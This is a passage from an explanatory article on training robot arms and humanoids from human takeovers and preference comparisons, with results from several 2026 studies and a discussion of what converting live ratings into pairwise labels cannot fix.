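This weighting matters because treating every takeover as a reliable preference would produce many wrong labels. The Q-OIL study found that people's corrections often aren't improvements.

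Mo and colleagues tested the trained arm without human help. SILRI, one of the methods they compared, trains the robot partly to imitate the operator's corrections.

| Task | OHP-RL | SILRI | HIL-SERL | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a bell from above | 100% | 100% | 98% | 64% |
| Pushing a ball | 70% | 46% | 36% | 26% |
| Moving a sandbag | 68% | 66% | 16% | 12% |

OHP-RL had a clear lead only in pushing the ball. Its lead on the sandbag was two percentage points, which could easily be chance, although Mo and colleagues say that it substantially outperformed every other method there too.

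The comparisons helped more when the corrections were vague. In another sandbag test, the operator moved the arm away from danger but didn't guide it towards the right path. SILRI's success rate fell from 66% to 30%, and OHP-RL's from 68% to 52%. Imitation treats the operator's action as the right one, while a comparison assumes only that it was better than the robot's.

Comparisons weren't enough by themselves. When Mo and colleagues removed reinforcement learning from the bell task, success fell to 34%. With a constant β of 0.5, success was 76%.

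Takeovers also contain information about the moments before them. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang (2026) converted 876 corrections from the block-sorting study into two kinds of comparison. The first ranks the corrected movement above the one the robot had planned. The second ranks each moment before the takeover above the next, on the assumption that the robot's behaviour got steadily worse until the person stepped in.

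Comparisons from after the takeover were especially good at identifying the person's goal, while those from before were better at predicting when someone would step in. Comparing neighbouring moments generally worked better than comparing all earlier moments with all later ones. Under the steadily-worse assumption, the average error in predicting the time to a takeover was 0.94 seconds for neighbours and 1.14 seconds for all pairs. This agrees with Pref-GUIDE's choice of short windows. The data come from people supervising a physical arm, but Wang hasn't yet used these comparisons to train a robot's behaviour.

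Takeovers can also train a separate preference model that guides the robot's choice of movement without retraining the original policy, as in *PreferenceFlow* (2026).

### What conversion cannot repair

Converting live ratings into pairwise preferences corrects for gradual shifts in the trainer's rating scale. If she becomes stricter by the same amount for every movement, the order of her ratings within a short window stays the same. Conversion can't correct a rating that was wrong when she gave it.

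Suppose the ratings in the first column of the cup example arrive one reading late and the software doesn't correct for this. The wrist roll then gets the 0.56 she meant for the lift, and levelling the cup gets the −0.20 she meant for the roll. The software records that she preferred rolling to levelling. Shorter windows don't help, because the software still assigns the ratings to the wrong movements.

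In the humanoid experiment, Zhu and colleagues raised the robot's reward from about 3,340 to 3,863 by using the known delay to convert late takeovers into comparisons. This closed a little under two thirds of the gap between late and prompt takeovers, although results varied considerably between runs. The expert was a program whose exact delay was available to the software, so a real supervisor's takeovers would probably be harder to correct.

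Another limit is that the converted comparisons needed absolute cost information to keep the predicted costs realistic. In the highway simulation, 99% of drives ended early when the software learned only from these comparisons, almost three times as many as with the full method. The full method also learned from expert actions with random errors added, where the size of each error gave a definite cost.

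If the trainer looks away and leaves the pointer still, every pair of clips from that period becomes a tie, even if the cup is upright in one clip and spilling in the other. The software should drop such periods before it converts the live signal into pairwise labels.

Conversion also preserves mistaken judgements, such as a high rating for the fast swing that tips the cup over. Voting can outweigh one person's mistake, but if most trainers watch from the same angle and make the same mistake, it makes the wrong label look more certain.

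When a person takes over to correct a robot's mistake, the robot can wrongly learn that the mistake was good. *ReF-HIL* (2026) explains that if the person recovers from the error and completes the task, the final reward can raise the estimated value of the robot's earlier actions, including the error. PACT, the method in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), uses successful demonstrations as well as the takeovers to find these overvalued actions and lower their value. It averaged 82.5% success, compared with 58.0% for HIL-SERL, and people controlled the robot for 32.3% of steps instead of 47.1%.

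### Comparisons first, live input later

A developer can also collect comparisons before anyone supervises the robot live. Annotators compare recordings of early attempts, the software learns roughly what people want, and a person steps in later when the robot makes mistakes. Bıyık's *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* describes a research programme that follows this order. Comparisons and other simple feedback adapt the robot to its user, and takeovers then help it keep improving. The programme consists of separate studies, so it doesn't show how much better the full sequence works than either signal alone.

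MILE, a method for learning from takeovers, also learns from the times when the person doesn't step in. It assumes that people take over when they expect their own action to be enough of an improvement on the robot's to justify the effort of intervening. If the person does nothing, the robot's behaviour was probably acceptable. As with silence from a trainer, this inference works only if the person is paying attention.

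*CLIFT* (Chen, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested the offline start on a real humanoid robot. People compared 100 pairs of recordings, including human-controlled demonstrations and the robot's early attempts. An AI model proposed several sets of step-by-step scores for each recording, and the software kept those whose totals best matched people's choices. A reward model learned from these scores, which turned comparisons of whole attempts into a signal for individual steps, the reverse of Pref-GUIDE.

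The robot then practised. The software compared each stretch of movement with others that had started from a similar view, and marked it as good if its score was in the top 30%. After two rounds of 100 attempts per task, the robot succeeded close to 100% of the time at packing a box, inserting a bottle into a carrier and passing a plate between hands. Nobody gave live feedback during this practice, so CLIFT shows that offline comparisons can be a strong start, but it doesn't show what a live trainer would add.

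In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, annotators compare recordings on qualities they name themselves, such as speed or carefulness. After each round of training, they can judge new recordings and add qualities. On six tasks, four of them with a real arm, this method outperformed success labels and single overall comparisons by 38 percentage points.

A live operator who starts taking over at the beginning of training may waste effort. In one task in *Mulligan* (2026), operators took over from the first step under three schedules, for 12 hours in total. No policy exceeded 8% success during those sessions, and the robot never succeeded in 637 training attempts without help. One session then continued without takeovers and reached 30% success after 200,000 steps, while a run that had never had an operator reached it after 150,000. Takeovers did speed up the rest of training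 once the robot could succeed alone.

This is one task, and other systems have used early takeovers successfully. For the cup-and-shelf arm, a developer could start with comparisons of recorded attempts and let the arm practise within its safety limits until it first puts a cup on the shelf. Someone still has to be ready to stop the arm while it practises, but they can wait to make teaching corrections until it has succeeded on its own.
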